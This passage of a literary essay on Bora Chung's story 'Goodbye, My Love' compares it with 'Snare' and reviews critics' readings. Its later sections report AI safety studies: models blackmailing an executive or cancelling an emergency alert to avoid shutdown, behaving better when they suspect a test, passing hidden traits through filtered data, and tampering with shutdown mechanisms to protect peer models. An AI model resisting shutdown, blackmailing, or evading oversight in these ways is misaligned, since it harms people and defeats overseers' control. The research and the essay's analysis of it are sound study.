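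In an interview quoted in the same description, Chung says that she thinks of her stories less as revenge than as action and reaction, where whatever a person does brings an equal and opposite reaction. This suits "Goodbye, My Love" fairly well, since the narrator decides that she can do without Model 1 as she is, and the companions decide that they can do without the narrator. But the two acts aren't quite equal, because the narrator probably meant to keep Model 1's memories, while nobody makes a copy of the narrator.

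### The fox in "Snare"

"Snare" is the story in the collection most like "Goodbye, My Love". A man finds a trapped fox bleeding what looks like gold. She asks him in a human voice to let her go, but he takes her home and keeps her alive and wounded so that he can sell what she bleeds.

When the fox dies, the man discovers that his son can bleed gold too, but only just after drinking his twin sister's blood. The father has the boy feed on the girl and then bleeds the boy. His wife walks in on all three. ArtReview's *Cautionary Tales of Capitalism* lists murder, cannibalism and incest among the consequences.

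According to the Publishers Weekly review, the fox curses her captor and the curse works through his children. The curse depends on his greed, since his son's blood would have done no harm if he had been content with the money he had already made. His children suffer at least as much as he does. In "Goodbye, My Love," the companion the narrator wronged punishes her directly, and no account mentions another human victim.

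The captive fox can speak at the start and asks for exactly what she wants, so the man knows what he is refusing. Once he starts hurting her, she never speaks again, which Strange Horizons takes to mean that exploitation has turned her into a tool. Model 1 is silent until the end, when it is too late for the narrator to act on a complaint. This makes the narrator less guilty than the man, as does her wanting company rather than money. But she does not seem to have wondered what Model 1 wanted, while the man at least heard what the fox wanted.

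The fox's curse and Model 1's resentment both spread to others. The Korean newsletter readroamrepeat identifies inheritance and contagion as important themes for Chung, whose curses always pass from one person to relatives and others nearby. The newsletter doesn't apply this to "Goodbye, My Love", but synchronization is an obvious example. The fox's curse is supernatural, whereas the narrator helped develop the machines that pass Model 1's resentment along.

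### How critics have judged the story

Critics disagree about whether the killing is a surprise. Strange Horizons presents the narrator's fate as inevitable because she owns the beings she wants to be close to. Chun calls the ending a twist, in which an apparent love story between a human and a robot gives readers a false sense of security and then ends in "a bleak trans-species betrayal". In a later issue, readroamrepeat compares most endings in *Cursed Bunny* to the jump scares of horror films, in which something leaps out with little warning and the story is over.

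An ending can be both surprising and inevitable if readers recognize the clues only afterward. The narrator calls Model 1 "mine", which is one such clue because it sounds like affection on a first reading. Chun's word "betrayal" describes the ending as the narrator would see it, though Model 1 would presumably say that the narrator betrayed her first.

Grimoire of Horror finds the story misplaced in the collection and its plot the most familiar of the ten, but thinks it works well as a meditation on abuse, love and memory. The complaint about the plot is fair, because robots have been turning on their makers since Čapek's *R.U.R.*, which Chung taught for years. Her robots have a less familiar grievance, though, since Čapek's are workers and Model 1 rebels against somebody who loves her. "Abuse" seems a strong word for what the narrator does, unless it includes owning a being that can resent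 being owned.

A reviewer for the Indian magazine Frontline found the story sentimental and successful. Readroamrepeat calls it horror at heart but doesn't include it among the four stories that made the strongest impression, one of which is "Snare". Murad's review doesn't mention it. Chung is fonder of the story than most critics are.

### Whether Chung meant it as a warning

In her author's note to the 2023 revised Korean edition, Chung writes that the book has no particular lesson or message. She classes her stories as popular literature, and readroamrepeat quotes her as saying that such literature exists for pleasure rather than teaching. She had already told Publishers Weekly, "I don't think about a message."

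Some reviewers read her differently. Ian Macallen of the Chicago Review of Books, quoted by The Booker Prizes, calls the stories "morality tales" in which sinners get their punishment. Chung told Publishers Weekly that "The Head" is about how nobody wants to listen to women, but she told Yoo that realistic criticism of society risks becoming a statement instead of fiction. In The Wheeler Centre's *Surreal Realities and Cursed Bunnies with Bora Chung*, she says that if any of her stories has a message, the emotion is the message.

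Chung came closest to drawing a warning from "Goodbye, My Love" in a December 2022 NPR interview, WBAA's *Bora Chung on her collection of short stories 'Cursed Bunny'*. The host, Ayesha Rascoe, brought up the robot story and asked whether society depends too much on technology and whether people mistreat it as they give it more lifelike responsibilities. Chung didn't answer the question about mistreatment. She said that machines learn from data full of human hatred and prejudice, that this will backfire, and that she is afraid of machines.

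Rascoe compared this to Frankenstein's monster. Chung replied that creating something you don't understand is less dangerous if you know you never will understand it. But makers who think they are gods and that their creation "will always listen to me" are "walking into deeper trouble", she said. Rascoe said this had definitely happened in the story, and moved on before Chung could respond.

The interview doesn't contradict the author's note, because Chung was answering a question about AI and it was Rascoe who applied the answer to the story. Rascoe had asked about cruelty to machines, but Chung warned about the arrogance of the people who make them.

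### Do mistreated machines retaliate?

Most readers would probably draw the same warning from the plot as Rascoe does, that a machine will take revenge if you treat it badly. No real machine has done what Model 1 does, but researchers have tested how AI models behave when given evidence that somebody is about to replace them.

In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. In the main experiment, a model managed the email of a fictional company and was instructed to promote American industrial competitiveness. It read that the company was changing its strategy and that an executive planned to shut the model down at five o'clock that afternoon and replace it with a new one. Other emails revealed that the executive was having an affair.

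Many of the models threatened to expose the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did this in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. When Lynch and colleagues removed both the threat to the model and the conflict between its goal and the company's, the blackmail nearly disappeared.

In another scenario, closer to the story's ending, the executive was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic alert to the emergency services. Most of the models would cancel it. Lynch and colleagues called the setup extremely contrived and knew of no such behaviour outside experiments.

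Anthropic had also run a version of the blackmail test before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In runs where the emails stated that the replacement would share the model's values and be more capable, Claude Opus 4 still attempted blackmail 84% of the time. The narrator may have thought a duplicate would be a kindness to Model 1, but a similar assurance did little to change Claude Opus 4's behavior.

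Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had completed the test without blackmailing anyone. Part of this improvement over earlier models could come from models recognising the test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of knowing it was being tested, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. But the company had also changed its training methods, and found that training on the reasons for good behaviour worked better than training on examples of good behaviour alone.

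None of this is evidence of resentment. Resentment is about something already done, as Model 1's complaint against the narrator is, but the models in the experiment were trying to affect what would happen at five o'clock. Blackmail was useful to them whether or not they felt anything, because they could not promote American industry if they no longer existed. In a related experiment, a conflict of goals was enough to make some models leak confidential documents, even without a threat of replacement.

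No one in the experiment had treated the models badly, either. Lynch and colleagues didn't compare a considerate employer with a cruel one, which would be the obvious way to test whether mistreatment leads to retaliation. A better test for resentment would be whether a model harms the executive when the shutdown is certain and the harm gains it nothing. Even then, the model might only be imitating resentful characters in its training data.

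Imitation is a serious possibility, since Anthropic thinks the blackmail came originally from internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on preserving itself. The company cut the behaviour by more than two-thirds by training a model on documents about its principles together with fictional stories about AIs that behave well. If Anthropic is right, stories about vengeful robots may have contributed a little to the behaviour they warn of, though nobody has traced it to any particular story.

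### Obedience and understanding

Chung's own warning applies whether or not machines have feelings. The narrator of "Goodbye, My Love" thinks she understands Model 1, a robot built to be loving, but she could never have predicted from its loving behaviour what it would do with two working bodies.

Chung has also made this point about people's attitude to the rest of the world. She told Yoo that people are mistaken to think of themselves as superior beings who know everything. In The Wheeler Centre's *Bora Chung and the Challenge of Writing Scary Stories*, she says humans should stop seeing themselves as "some kind of ruler or owner of the planet". The narrator also owns her robots in the ordinary sense, and owning them makes her incurious.

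The Anthropic experiments support this warning better than the one about retaliation. The developers had trained these models to be helpful and avoid harm, and in everyday use they mostly behaved that way. That behavior gave little sign of what they would do when they had access to a company's email and faced a deadline. Direct orders helped only somewhat. When Lynch and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 explicit prohibitions, including one against using personal information as leverage, it still resorted to blackmail in 37% of runs.

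They also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was being tested or in a real situation. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded it was being tested. A maker who judged it by the second group would have thought it much safer than it was. The narrator is in a worse position because she has no test and relies on her memories of being loved.

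### What passes between linked machines

Neither Chung nor Rascoe mentioned another warning in the story, that linked machines may share more than their owner keeps track of.

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues show how something like this can happen. They instructed a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number, so somebody checking the data would have found no mention of owls. They then trained a second model on these numbers. It named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Harmful tendencies could spread in the same way.

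The effect appeared when the two models were copies of the same original or very close to it, but not when they were unrelated. Seth is much more advanced than Model 1, so it is hard to say whether the two would be similar enough for the effect to occur. The duplicate the narrator wanted would be similar enough, so even if she had deleted every record of the decision to replace Model 1, the duplicate might have picked up the resentment from the memories she kept.

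Models may also protect one another without such a transfer. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter and colleagues gave AI models tasks that would lead to another model's shutdown. Although nobody asked them to protect the other model, some tampered with the shutdown mechanism or tried to copy the other model's weights to safety. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown in nearly every run when the records showed that the other model had cooperated with it, and far less often when they showed that it had not. This behavior doesn't prove loyalty, just as the blackmail doesn't prove resentment, but an owner with several machines would have to plan for it either way.
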